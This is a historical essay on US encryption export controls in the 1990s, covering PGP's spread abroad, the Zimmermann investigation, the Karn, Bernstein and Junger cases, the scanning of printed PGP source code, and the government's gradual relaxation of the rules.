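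The cipher did not change. NIST even kept a sentence from the old specification that called for "special purpose electronic devices", although it now accepted a mainframe computer running DES from ordinary memory. Vendors seeking NIST validation for a DES program had to name the processor it ran on, so NIST still tied its approval to a particular kind of machine.

NIST's 1995 bulletin *The Data Encryption Standard* explained that software would allow "more flexible, cost-effective implementations". Private users had already been running DES in software for years, so NIST was recognising an established practice. Accepting software implementations did not loosen export control. The bulletin warned that DES programs, like DES devices, were still subject to the State Department's arms regulations for most purposes.

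### Where hardware kept its place

Special hardware remained in use wherever users needed to encrypt faster than a computer could alongside its other work, or needed a kind of protection that software could not give. Schneier described the encryption hardware on sale in the mid-1990s as mostly modules for banks, boxes for communications links, and boards that plugged into PCs.

The boxes that encrypted communications links were clearly faster than software on ordinary computers. VLSI Technology's 1993 chip could handle 1.6 billion bits a second. According to Diffie and Landau, computers could encrypt about a billion bits a second at the start of the 21st century. Link boxes were also easier to install than software. A user could plug one in between a computer and its modem without changing any programs, and a telephone or fax machine might have no general-purpose computer to run encryption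 software.

Banks used their modules to check passwords and manage keys, and wanted them to resist tampering. A manufacturer can seal a module, or coat a chip so that any attempt to open it destroys the circuits. The plug-in boards for PCs had no such protection, since protecting a board inside an exposed computer would have achieved little. People bought these boards mainly for speed, so they were the most likely to become unnecessary as PCs got faster.

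Military users had further reasons to keep dedicated equipment. Schneier noted that a dedicated encryption box is much easier to shield against leaking signals than a whole computer is. NIST's decision to allow software also did not apply to secret information, or to systems used to command troops or built into weapons, because the NSA set the requirements for these.

Export officials could still recognise much of this equipment as military. Diffie and Landau cite the devices that identify friendly aircraft to military radar, as well as equipment built to survive rough handling in the field or to meet military limits on stray signals.

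## How PGP spread by network, disk and printed book

PGP's passage out of the United States left an unusually full record, because prosecutors, defence lawyers and enthusiasts all took an interest in it.

### The release in June 1991

Zimmermann was a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, who had worked for the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons and thought that peace activists needed protection from government eavesdropping. According to Steven Johnson's profile of him, *The Crypto Wars*, Zimmermann hurried to finish the program because of a bill that came before the Senate in January 1991 but never became law. One clause expressed the "sense of Congress" that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when authorised by law. The clause was not binding, but Zimmermann took it as a sign that Congress would soon require government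 access. He missed five mortgage payments while he finished the program.

Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends on 5 June 1991. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalled that Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, a network for political groups that was accessible to activists around the world. Kelly Goen posted it to Usenet, a system of discussion groups whose computers passed new postings to one another, and uploaded it to bulletin boards around the country that people reached by modem. In *PGP timeline FAQ... comments requested*, Adam Back (1995) repeated a story, which he marked as an allegation, that Goen had driven from one pay phone to the next with a portable computer and a device for sending data through the handset, so that the authorities could not stop him before he had finished. Back, who was at the University of Exeter in England, was asking readers to correct his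 draft.

At Zimmermann's request, Goen labelled the Usenet posting "US only". Zimmermann thought the label controlled where the posting went, but it was advisory and made little difference to how Usenet's computers passed the posting along. The manual for version 1.0, dated 5 June (Phil's Pretty Good Software, 1991), has a section on export controls, so Zimmermann plainly knew the rules existed.

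Nobody seems to have recorded when the first copy of PGP arrived abroad, but nothing blocked the posting, so it probably took days at most. A Latvian wrote to Zimmermann that PGP was "widespread from Baltic to Far East". Johnson dates the message to late 1991, but the Latvian's fear of a dictatorship in Russia would also fit October 1993, when Boris Yeltsin's troops shelled the parliament. The next major version is firmer evidence of early spread abroad, because volunteers in several countries helped write it and it came out only fifteen months after the first.

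### Later versions from abroad

Zimmermann had planned to set PGP aside for a while and catch up on his mortgage, but programmers around the world wrote to him offering to improve it. They released PGP 2.0 in September 1992. It ran on MS-DOS, several kinds of Unix, the Amiga and the Atari, and came in about ten foreign languages. Xuejia Lai and James Massey designed its new cipher, IDEA, at a university in Zurich. One of the volunteers, Colin Plumb, was a student in Toronto who had found PGP on a computer network and sent Zimmermann an admiring letter. The profile *Zimmermann's PGP* (1993) describes him sleeping in Zimmermann's computer room during a two-week visit. The United States generally required no licence for encryption products meant for use in Canada, so Plumb's copy may have been lawful.

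US law let anyone bring encryption into the country, but Americans needed a licence to send it out again, even if it was an unaltered foreign program. Foreign volunteers could therefore share improvements with everyone, while Americans could not lawfully send theirs abroad without a licence.

A private company also tried to stop PGP, which used the RSA cipher without a licence. Jim Bidzos, whose company controlled the American patent, pressed online services and universities to take PGP off their computers. These large American institutions had a lot to lose in court, which made them easier to threaten than anonymous users. *Cypher Wars*, Garfinkel's 1994 article in Wired, reports that Bidzos could not keep the program from spreading. He had no patent to enforce abroad, because RSA's inventors had published the cipher before applying for one, and most other countries refuse a patent in that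 case.

The patent dispute ended in a compromise in which PGP 2.5 used the company's own RSA routines and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became the official distributor inside the United States. Back said each new version left the country within minutes of its release. The licence for the company's routines forbade export, so foreign users were in breach of copyright. Back thought most of them did not care, but businesses and other large organisations had lawyers who did. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian, solved the problem by assembling an international edition with Zimmermann's original routines, which also ran faster.

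In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recalled that Robert Morris, who had retired from the NSA, told him in 2004 that the agency had been particularly concerned about PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program. Many others would learn from it how to build strong public-key software, Morris said.

### The investigation of Zimmermann

US Customs became interested in PGP shortly after version 2.0 appeared. In February 1993 two federal agents telephoned Zimmermann from San Jose, California, and proposed travelling to Colorado to see him. Within months a California grand jury was gathering evidence on whether he had broken the arms export law. The maximum fine was $1 million. Johnson gives the maximum prison term as five years, while Back put it at ten for each count. When Zimmermann returned from a trip to Hungary and Romania, customs agents searched his bags twice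 and warned him to expect the same every time he came home.

In *Dubois' correspondence*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, told a journalist that his client had not personally uploaded PGP anywhere. The friend who uploaded it to Usenet had put it on a computer in the United States and labeled it with a request that it stay in the country. A prosecutor would have had to persuade a court that this upload was an export and that Zimmermann had intended one.

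Zimmermann wrote in 2021 that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments, but that he could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped prosecutors prove intent. This seems to conflict with his account of asking for a label that he believed would keep the program in the United States. He may have wanted to protect himself legally while hoping that other people would spread the program abroad.

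The investigation ended on 11 January 1996. The US Attorney's office told Dubois that it would not prosecute his client, and announced that it would not prosecute "any individuals" over the Usenet posting. It refused to give its reasons. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), drawing on newspaper reports, adds that the prosecutor, William Keane, had consulted the Justice Department and other administration officials.

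Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, offered some guesses. Zimmermann might not have broken the law. The government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American computer was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. It might also have wanted to avoid a public argument over whether Americans had a right to private communication. Dubois also disclosed that investigators had pursued a second person, whom he still would not name.

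Neither side treated the decision to drop the case as a change in the law. Dubois warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal, and Keane told the Wall Street Journal, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (quoted in McCullagh, 1996, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*). By closing the case without a trial, the government kept the threat of prosecution, which still mattered to companies and universities but had less effect on individuals. Back had seen several people at American sites post encryption software openly, apparently without trouble, and thought the government had made Zimmermann a scapegoat to discourage others. Zimmermann thought the investigation had made PGP more popular.

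### Why copying defeats a border control

Convicting Zimmermann would have punished him but not recalled the copies of his program. The National Research Council thought officials could control encryption hardware much like munitions, but not software, partly because software was easy to copy.

The committee had supposed that two copies abroad were harmless and that 20 million might not be. If, for illustration, the number of copies doubled every month, two copies would grow to more than 20 million during the 24th month. Stopping one of those two copies at the border would delay this by one month. If smugglers tried to take out 200 copies, stopping 198 of them would delay it by less than seven months, because seven doublings multiply the number of copies by 128. The same calculation applies to any file that people want to copy, including the weights of an AI model.

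In practice officials had little chance of stopping 99 percent. Michael Johnson, a Colorado programmer, pointed out in *Crypto Controls in the USA* (1994) that any place with telephones, computers and modems was one or two calls away from strong encryption, and that free countries did not routinely monitor international calls. To police software exports, the United States would have had to inspect its own citizens' calls and email, and even then it might not have recognised the software. Back's history includes a working RSA program in three lines of Perl, which people added to the bottom of their emails as a joke about the export rules. Back guessed that it had left the country a few hundred thousand times.

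Most people who copied PGP faced little threat of punishment. A foreigner who downloaded it from an American computer probably broke no law at home and had little reason to fear extradition. The American who ran the computer might get into trouble, so Back asked foreigners to avoid American sites out of politeness. By the end of 1995 they no longer needed American sites, because thousands of sites elsewhere offered the program.

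### A book and a disk with the same code

While PGP was spreading by network, other opponents of the controls tested the rules with printed code. It was unclear whether the arms regulations' exemption for published information covered a printed computer program. In November 1993 an official told Michael Johnson that the exemptions for technical data did not apply to encryption source code. Johnson concluded from this that most of the larger American bookshops and libraries had munitions on their shelves.

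On 12 February 1994, Phil Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department which control list the first edition of Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* (1994) belonged on. The book included printed source code for ciphers such as DES and IDEA. William Robinson (1994), who directed the office that licensed arms exports, replied on 2 March that the book was in the public domain, so the State Department had no say over its export. He added that this ruling did not cover two disks of source code that readers could order from Schneier.

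Karn then prepared a disk that held only the code in the book. In his March request, Karn (1994) described the information on it as the same "character by character". His covering letter said the only remaining issue was whether it mattered that the code was on magnetic media instead of paper (Karn, 1994).

In a letter of 11 May 1994, Robinson of the State Department classed the disk as a "defense article" that nobody could export without a licence. He denied that it was an exact representation of the book, because each listing had its own file, which a user could easily compile into a working program. He called this "added value" for anyone who wanted to build encryption into a product. His list of the ciphers on the disk included the Vigenère cipher, which is centuries old, and Enigma, the German cipher of the Second World War.

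*Legal Cases*, an annotated archive from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, inferred that the government was controlling the disk because it was useful, whereas a reader of the book would have to type the code in by hand.

Karn appealed twice. The State Department (1994) rejected the first appeal in October, saying the code was "of such a strategic level" as to need a licence. The exemption for public material covered technical data, which under the regulations did not include encryption software. In the final refusal, the State Department (1995) argued that technical data is know-how, such as an explanation of how to build or repair a weapon. It said the government controlled encryption software because the software could encrypt messages, whatever information it might also convey, so requiring a licence did not restrict speech.

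The distinction between disk and book has some basis. Someone can use a program on a disk without understanding it, while typing one in from a book is slow and easy to get wrong. For example, the tables in DES that replace six bits with four have 512 entries in total, and a program with one mistyped entry may compile and run but will produce messages that a correct copy of DES cannot decrypt. But the theory did not explain why the book should be exempt from export control, since it differed from the disk only in the work needed to copy the code into a computer, where it could perform the same encryption.

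Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected all his claims, including the free-speech argument that Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger were making in their own lawsuits. During Karn's appeal, the government moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls, and the appeals court sent the case back. Karn's lawyers put the same question to the new regulator. The Commerce Department (1997) replied on 22 August that printed source code needed no licence but the same code on a disk did. The lawyers had pointed out that the code was already on the Internet, but the department said this made no difference because it regulated encryption software as a product.

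By then, about 30,000 people around the world had bought the book.

### PGP's source code as a book

In 1995, MIT Press published *PGP Source Code and Internals*, which contained the program's complete source code and, according to Johnson, was 600 pages long. In his introduction, Zimmermann presented the book as a direct response to the investigation.

This book had no clearance like the one Karn had obtained for *Applied Cryptography*. Michael Hortmann, who taught mathematics at the University of Bremen in Germany, noted in *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995) that its foreword warned readers they might not be allowed to export it, and that international book distributors were selling it anyway. By September 1995 his students had scanned the whole book, producing about 150 million bytes of images, and were using optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn them back into text.

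Anyone in Bremen could have downloaded the same program in minutes, but Hortmann wanted to be able to prove that his copy came from a book and not from an illegal transfer. He therefore planned to keep the page images, the raw text and every intermediate file. He was still asking whether German law would let him publish the result, and had promised to release it only once he was satisfied that it did.

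### Scanning PGP 5.0

After the investigation closed, Zimmermann founded PGP Inc., which planned from the start for foreigners to scan its next major version. Gene Hoffman, the company's head of business development, recalled in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that he and its lawyers decided to print the source code in OCR-B, a typeface for machines to read. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, the printed code filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages and appeared in mid-June 1997, before the program itself.

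Accounts conflict on how the books left the country. The Irish Times reported that Schumacher and other activists had bought them and brought them to Norway, and quoted Schumacher's statement that Zimmermann and PGP Inc. had "no part in this". Hoffman wrote that he and Bob Kohn, the company's lawyer, had placed copies in Californian bookshops and waited for a shop to send one abroad. When this took too long, he secretly packed a FedEx box and gave it to an activist called Lucky Green, who posted it. Schumacher may not have known where the box came from. If Hoffman's account is right, the company was more involved than Schumacher publicly stated.

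The books then went through several stages:

1. The organisers scanned the pages and ran OCR software on the images.
2. They sent the resulting text to volunteers outside the United States. Green (1997), in *Re: New PGP signatures*, wrote that each would receive 100 pages and needed no scanner, only a computer with Perl and a C compiler.
3. The volunteers ran a program that used the check codes on each page to find mistakes, and corrected them.
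4. The organisers put the corrected text together and compiled it into a working copy of PGP.

A check code is a number that a computer calculates from the characters in a passage. A simple one adds up the characters' standard code numbers. In the line "x=1;" these are 120, 61, 49 and 59, which add up to 289. If the OCR software mistakes the digit 1 for a lower-case letter L, whose number is 108, the total becomes 348. The proofreading program reports an error because this doesn't match the 289 printed on the page. The codes in the PGP books were more elaborate but served the same purpose.

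The checksums also caused trouble because they counted blank space. The books marked each tab with a visible symbol, but a reader could not tell whether there were also ordinary spaces next to it, so a line that looked correct could still fail its check.

On 13 August 1997, roughly eight weeks after the books went on sale, the pseudonymous report *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) announced that PGP 5.0 had compiled successfully and put the number of proofreaders at about 80. The project's own description, which Financial Cryptography (2008) reproduced, mentions more than 70 people from all over Europe and over 1,000 hours of work.

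Six months later, two people did the same for PGP 5.5. Camphausen, who had helped to proofread the earlier version, wanted to know how the new one had appeared so suddenly, and thought the credibility of the international edition depended on the answer. Teun Nijssen, of the computer centre at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, told him that he and Schumacher had done the work between Christmas and 5 January (Camphausen 1998, *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*).

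| | PGP 5.0 | PGP 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages to correct | Over 6,000 | About 5,000 |
| People | 70 to 80 | 2 |
| Hours of work | Over 1,000 | About 100 |
| Time from start to finish | About 8 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| Work per page | About 10 minutes | About 1.2 minutes |

The scanner now had an automatic feeder, which took 50 pages at a time and never jammed in about 10,000 pages. Nijssen gave most of the credit to the books, which had a clearer typeface and visible marks for repeated spaces, and came with a much better repair program. PGP Inc. had also published a separate volume, *Tools for Publishing Source Code via OCR*, which explained how to set up one model of scanner. Correcting 100 pages took between half an hour and four hours.

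The worst part of the first project was a compressed archive that the company had printed as text. People can spot a misspelt word in a program, but a compressed archive looks like random characters, and one wrong character can ruin it. In the second project, Nijssen rescanned every page of the archive that failed its check. This cut the number of bad pages from 217 to 30, and then to 6. He corrected those six by hand because the printer had left too little ink at the margins.

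None of this needed rare skills or equipment. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Re: Comments on PGP5.0 OCR* (1997) had worked for a company that put medical journals on CD-ROM. The company sent most of its pages to Asia, where scanning and proofreading text was already big business.

### Did the books end the controls?

Hoffman's memoir treats the FedEx box as historically important. The Commerce Department investigated, he wrote, and told Kohn two weeks later that selling a book was not illegal. "Within a few short months" the government moved strong encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce controls, which he described as easy to satisfy and generally exempting open-source software.

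The dates rule this out. The administration announced the transfer on 1 October 1996, President Clinton ordered it on 15 November, and it took effect on 30 December, more than five months before PGP Inc. published the books. Hoffman's own story fits this sequence better than his conclusion does, because before the transfer he would have expected a call from the State Department, which then controlled encryption exports.

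The transfer did not free the software from export control either. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996), which carried out the transfer, states that it "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". The new rules excluded encryption from the usual Commerce exemption for publicly available software, as Karn found when he applied in 1997.

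The State Department had already conceded in 1994 that the printed source code in *Applied Cryptography* was outside its export controls. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, exempted printed source code in general from the Commerce controls, but not the same code on a disk or CD-ROM. The bureau also reserved the option of controlling "scannable" source code in print. The special typeface and check codes in the PGP volumes made them about as easy to scan as a book could be, so Hoffman and Kohn were taking a real risk even though the text of the rule favoured them.

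Foreigners had been using PGP since 1991, before the books reached them. The Irish Times noted that even the American release of version 5.0 was already on a computer in the Netherlands while volunteers were still scanning the books.

The books did provide a lawful copy. Private users had never much minded where their software came from, but a bank or a university with a legal department might refuse a program smuggled out of the United States. Schumacher could promise such users that "everything about this is perfectly legal", so the books weakened the controls among the institutions that had been most likely to obey them.

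They also showed publicly how little the rule depended on what the code could do. The government said it controlled encryption software because the software could encrypt, yet it let 6,000 printed pages of the code leave the country while forbidding anyone to send the same characters on a disk. Delay was one of the controls' stated aims, but the rule delayed the lawful edition of PGP 5.0 by only about eight weeks and the unlawful one hardly at all. The volunteers also had to do their 1,000 hours of work only once, since everyone else could then download the result.

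## What the controls still achieved after 1991, and why they were given up

PGP probably reached foreign users within days of its release in 1991, yet for most of the decade American software companies kept selling weak encryption abroad, and many of their American customers got it too. Most people used these companies' programs, so the export rules still affected how much of the world's traffic an eavesdropper could read, even though anyone with a modem could get strong encryption.

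### The 40-bit deal

In 1990 the State Department began moving mass-market programs with encryption to the lighter Commerce controls, one case at a time. Companies wanted a rule they could design for. Under a 1992 agreement, a program qualified automatically for the Commerce controls if it used a 40-bit key with RC2 or RC4. RSA Data Security, which sold RSA licences, treated the designs of both ciphers as trade secrets. Diffie and Landau describe the agreement as a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, but an NSA chronology in the National Research Council's report names the Software Publishers Association instead of RSA Data Security.

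The State Department attached further conditions, which it printed in a newsletter rather than in its published regulations:

- Neither the user nor another program could be able to change the cipher or the length of its key.
- A program that included both ciphers could not run the same data through both, since encrypting twice might have made a message harder to read.
- If a public-key cipher such as RSA delivered the 40-bit key, its own key could have at most 512 bits.

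To check that a product used the approved cipher, officials sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result, which had to match the known answer.

Officials also guarded against products that a customer could strengthen later. They controlled programs that contained no encryption but had a socket where the user could plug in a cipher. The regulations did not mention such programs, but companies understood the practice and did not challenge it. When the State Department moved a program to the Commerce Department's controls, it usually moved only the compiled version and kept the source code on the munitions list, because source code is easier to modify.

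The approved products gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to read an encrypted test order to Netscape's online shop. He divided the possible keys among about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions, which found the right one in 8 days after trying a little more than half. Doligez pointed out that many people had access to as much computing power as he had used. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate matched his 8-day result with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

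Diffie and Landau write that a personal computer could have broken a 40-bit message in about a month in 1992, which looks too fast. Doligez needed about 960 workstation-days to search half the keys, so one of his workstations would have taken roughly five years to try them all. In the early 1990s a 40-bit key could probably keep out a curious individual with one PC, but not a university, a company or an intelligence agency.

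### Why American users got weak encryption too

The export rules did not cover domestic sales, so Netscape made two versions of its web browser, Navigator. The boxed version, for sale in the United States and Canada, used a 128-bit key when it connected to an American website with equally strong software. The version offered on the Internet used a 40-bit key, because foreigners could download it. A 128-bit key has 2^88 (about 300 trillion trillion) times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. But the download was much more convenient, and far more Americans used it than the boxed version.

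Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many would not. Another large company, which the Council did not name, sold its main product in pieces that customers assembled themselves. It could not find a sensible way to make the encryption piece exportable, so its American customers got much less encryption than they otherwise would have.

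The controls even weakened software that officials had not meant to restrict. Kerberos, which checks the identity of people who log in to a network, could also encrypt their connections. Programs that only checked identities qualified for the lighter controls, but most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the encryption code to avoid risking a violation, including the DES routine that the identity check needed.

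Writing a second version of a program with a longer key cost relatively little. Most of the expense came from marketing, manufacturing and supporting two products. Diffie and Landau point out that a stronger domestic version would also show foreign customers that theirs was weaker.

American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad. A company that gave up those sales to sell a single version with strong encryption at home would have had to double its domestic sales to make up the loss. Few Americans chose software for its encryption, so selling the weak version to everyone was usually more profitable.

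The controls had more influence over a company like Netscape than over the volunteers who distributed PGP, because the company had foreign sales to lose and future releases that would need approval. It also chose the default settings, which most of its customers would never change.

Anyone could have smuggled the strong version of Navigator out of the country too, but a browser and a website can use only a cipher that both support. A foreigner with a 128-bit browser therefore still got a 40-bit connection to a website with export software. The National Research Council also thought corporate customers, who made most large purchases, were unlikely to rely on software without a reputable company behind it.

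Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for their effect in the United States as for their effect abroad. In the National Research Council's account, companies' ordinary decisions about cost were enough to produce the domestic effect, whatever officials intended. Either way, the government weakened domestic encryption without asking Congress for a law restricting it, which it would have had great difficulty getting.

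The controls also left foreign partners of American companies vulnerable. The State Department usually granted licences for stronger encryption to banks and to foreign firms under American control, but licences for other firms were harder to get. Burglars broke into one multinational's customer support office in China and apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the office belonged to a Chinese company, and export rules had hindered the use of encryption there.

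### The National Research Council's verdict

In 1996, a National Research Council committee found that the government and opponents of the controls were both partly right. Many opponents had expected the committee to support the government. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and many were former officials.

It concluded that supporters were right that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States. The controls had clearly limited American sales of products with encryption, and foreign companies had not filled the gap. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose software with encryption from a foreign manufacturer.

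Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by the end of March 1996. Most were specialised products, which users found less convenient than a word processor or browser with encryption built in. The company had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products it had brochures for.

The committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted keys of a single letter or digit and ignored case, so there were only 36 possible one-character keys. Its manual advised using at least six characters. Six characters allow 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, keys, about 500 times fewer than a 40-bit key allows. Another manual suggested that a user called Bill might choose the key "billbum", which contains his own name.

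American products were not necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography tested eight popular Macintosh programs and opened protected files from four of them in less than two hours. The controls therefore stopped some buyers from getting reputable American brands, but did not necessarily deny them good encryption.

Critics were also right that determined users could get strong encryption. The major powers made their own, and the committee estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download a program from the Internet. Companies could also get around the rules legally. An American firm could sell a program without encryption, including its source code, to a foreign firm that would add the encryption and resell it. In early 1996 RSA Data Security announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop encryption software, which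 might be stronger than anything the company could easily export.

Netscape's browser is better evidence that the controls worked than the low use of encryption abroad, which probably had other causes too. Netscape had already written a version with strong encryption but gave foreigners a weaker one because of the export rules. The controls had this measurable effect even though PGP had been available abroad for years.

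The committee recommended letting companies easily export products with DES. It did not think abolishing all the controls was reasonable in the short term, but warned that even maintaining their existing effectiveness would become "increasingly difficult".

### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In October 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop key recovery within those two years. Key recovery lets someone other than the user obtain the key, so that police, for example, can read the messages. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. The administration would also transfer control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department.

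The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* shows that the transfer left many of the munitions rules in place. The Commerce Department did not have to consider whether foreign companies sold equivalent encryption, although it had to make that check for other goods. The Justice Department also gained a vote on encryption exports.

The administration applied the same pressure in this bargain as in the 40-bit deal, but this time it gave way before the two years were up. In September 1998 it agreed to let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. Diffie and Landau call this "too little, too late", because customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits. Long keys seemed to cost no more than short ones, so customers saw no reason to accept less.

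These were the main changes:

| Date | What companies could newly export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| From the end of 1996 | 56-bit products | A promise to develop key recovery within two years |
| May 1997 | Products of any key length designed for financial transactions | One government review |
| Announced in 1998 | 56-bit products for almost all countries, and stronger ones for users such as insurers and hospitals | One government review |
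| January 2000 | Products of any key length for non-government customers, and retail products for governments too | One government review |
| October 2000 | Almost all products, for any customer in 23 countries | A request for review by the time of export |

While it loosened its own rules, the administration tried to persuade other governments to tighten theirs. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that included former Soviet allies, had replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee on export controls. Wassenaar's common rules had exempted mass-market encryption software, but in December 1998 its members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Each country still applied the agreement at its own discretion.

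European governments soon had a reason not to cooperate. A 1999 report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network that the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries used to monitor commercial communications channels. Many Europeans concluded that its purpose was to spy on their companies. According to Diffie and Landau, countries with very different encryption policies now agreed that they needed protection from American intelligence.

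On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that key length would no longer decide whether most products could be exported. The Bureau of Export Administration put this into effect the following January with a rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). A company could ship to non-government customers 30 days after submitting a product for review, unless officials objected. The rule kept a ban on exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

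Public encryption source code needed no review. Anyone who put it on the Internet only had to email the bureau its address, or a copy, by the time of posting. The bureau estimated that this would take five minutes. People who downloaded the code did not have to notify anyone, and a programmer did not break the rules merely because someone in a banned country might download it. In 1997 the same department had told Karn's lawyers that the code from a published book needed a licence if it was on a disk.

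The rule still required a licence for many sales to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau call it a clever compromise because it also restricted products that protected large communications networks, the main targets of American interception. Officials no longer tried to delay strong encryption for ordinary users, but they still learned how new products worked and had a say in sales to the customers who mattered most to the NSA.

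In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would stop controlling encryption exports among its members and to several close partners. The United States followed on 17 July. In October, the Bureau of Export Administration's second *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union's fifteen members and eight other countries, and let companies sell to those countries' governments. The stated reason was that American companies should not be at a disadvantage. The rule also freed compiled programs that people gave away, if their source code was already public.

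### What still needs a licence

The United States never abolished its encryption controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, a regulation last updated in February 2025, still requires a licence for exports to every country except Canada, although an exception covers most products. The encryption rules stop applying to ordinary mass-market products once the maker or the bureau has classified them.

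The Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, controls specialised products more closely. Its *License Exception ENC* requires companies to submit for classification any network infrastructure, unpublished source code and products customised for governments, and to report their sales twice a year. The bureau's guidance also requires a licence to sell tools for breaking into networks to governments outside a list of favoured countries. The exception does not cover embargoed countries.

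Public source code is now outside the export regulations, and its publisher has to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. A company that builds a new product from public code still has to classify the product, as the bureau's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* explains. When the bureau extended the exemption to more free programs, it observed that public software is by definition available to anyone who wants to download it, in a passage quoted in the newsletter of Visual Compliance, an export-compliance firm. Critics had been making a similar argument since the early 1990s.

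### Bernstein and Junger

While the administration was changing the rules, two lawsuits argued that they violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

Daniel Bernstein wrote a cipher called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The regulations controlled ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short, fixed-length output that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build a cipher around a hash function. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department nevertheless told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English, or even his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

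A federal judge in San Francisco, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing scheme was unconstitutional. In 1997 she ruled against the Commerce Department's version too. The government appealed, and that order had no effect during the appeal.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* on 6 May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She therefore concluded that making them get a licence before publishing was a prior restraint, a kind of censorship that American courts allow only with strict safeguards.

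The Commerce rules lacked those safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring the application to the president. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The government replied that it was regulating what source code did, regardless of any ideas it expressed. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech. In his dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson wrote that most people wanted encryption code to protect their messages, not to discuss it. He thought exporting it was more like supplying a tool than expressing an opinion.

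Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She did not decide whether compiled programs were speech, so her reasoning was little help to companies that sold finished software. But she refused to rewrite the regulations to save the parts that dealt with other products.

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges, and a majority of the active judges agreed on 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced its new policy. The order, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), also withdrew the May opinion, so it could not bind other courts. The rehearing never took place, and after the January 2000 rules came out, the court returned the case to the original three judges to reconsider. The case eventually went back to Patel.

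In February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein in writing that he could post his code. He continued the case against the new rules, and in 2002 a government lawyer assured Patel that officials would not enforce several parts of them. According to Bernstein's press release on cr.yp.to, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Patel then dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, and he could return to court if the government made a concrete threat against him.

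Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that a printed chapter of his textbook needed no licence, but that an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled programs. He lost in the district court in 1998. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

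The judges did not decide that the controls were unlawful. The government could still regulate source code because of what the code did, but it had to show that the harm was real and that the regulation would reduce it. The judges sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new rules. LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* reproduced a comment in which Junger described his own case, rather than Bernstein's, as the leading one on whether programs are speech. Neither case left a binding appeals court ruling against the controls.

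### Why the government gave way

The ease of copying software cannot by itself explain when the government gave up the controls. PGP had escaped export control by mid-1991, yet the government kept strict controls on companies for more than eight years after that. Because software was easy to copy, the government had power only over sellers with something to lose. During the 1990s those sellers became more determined to resist, and regulating them restricted less of the encryption that people could get.

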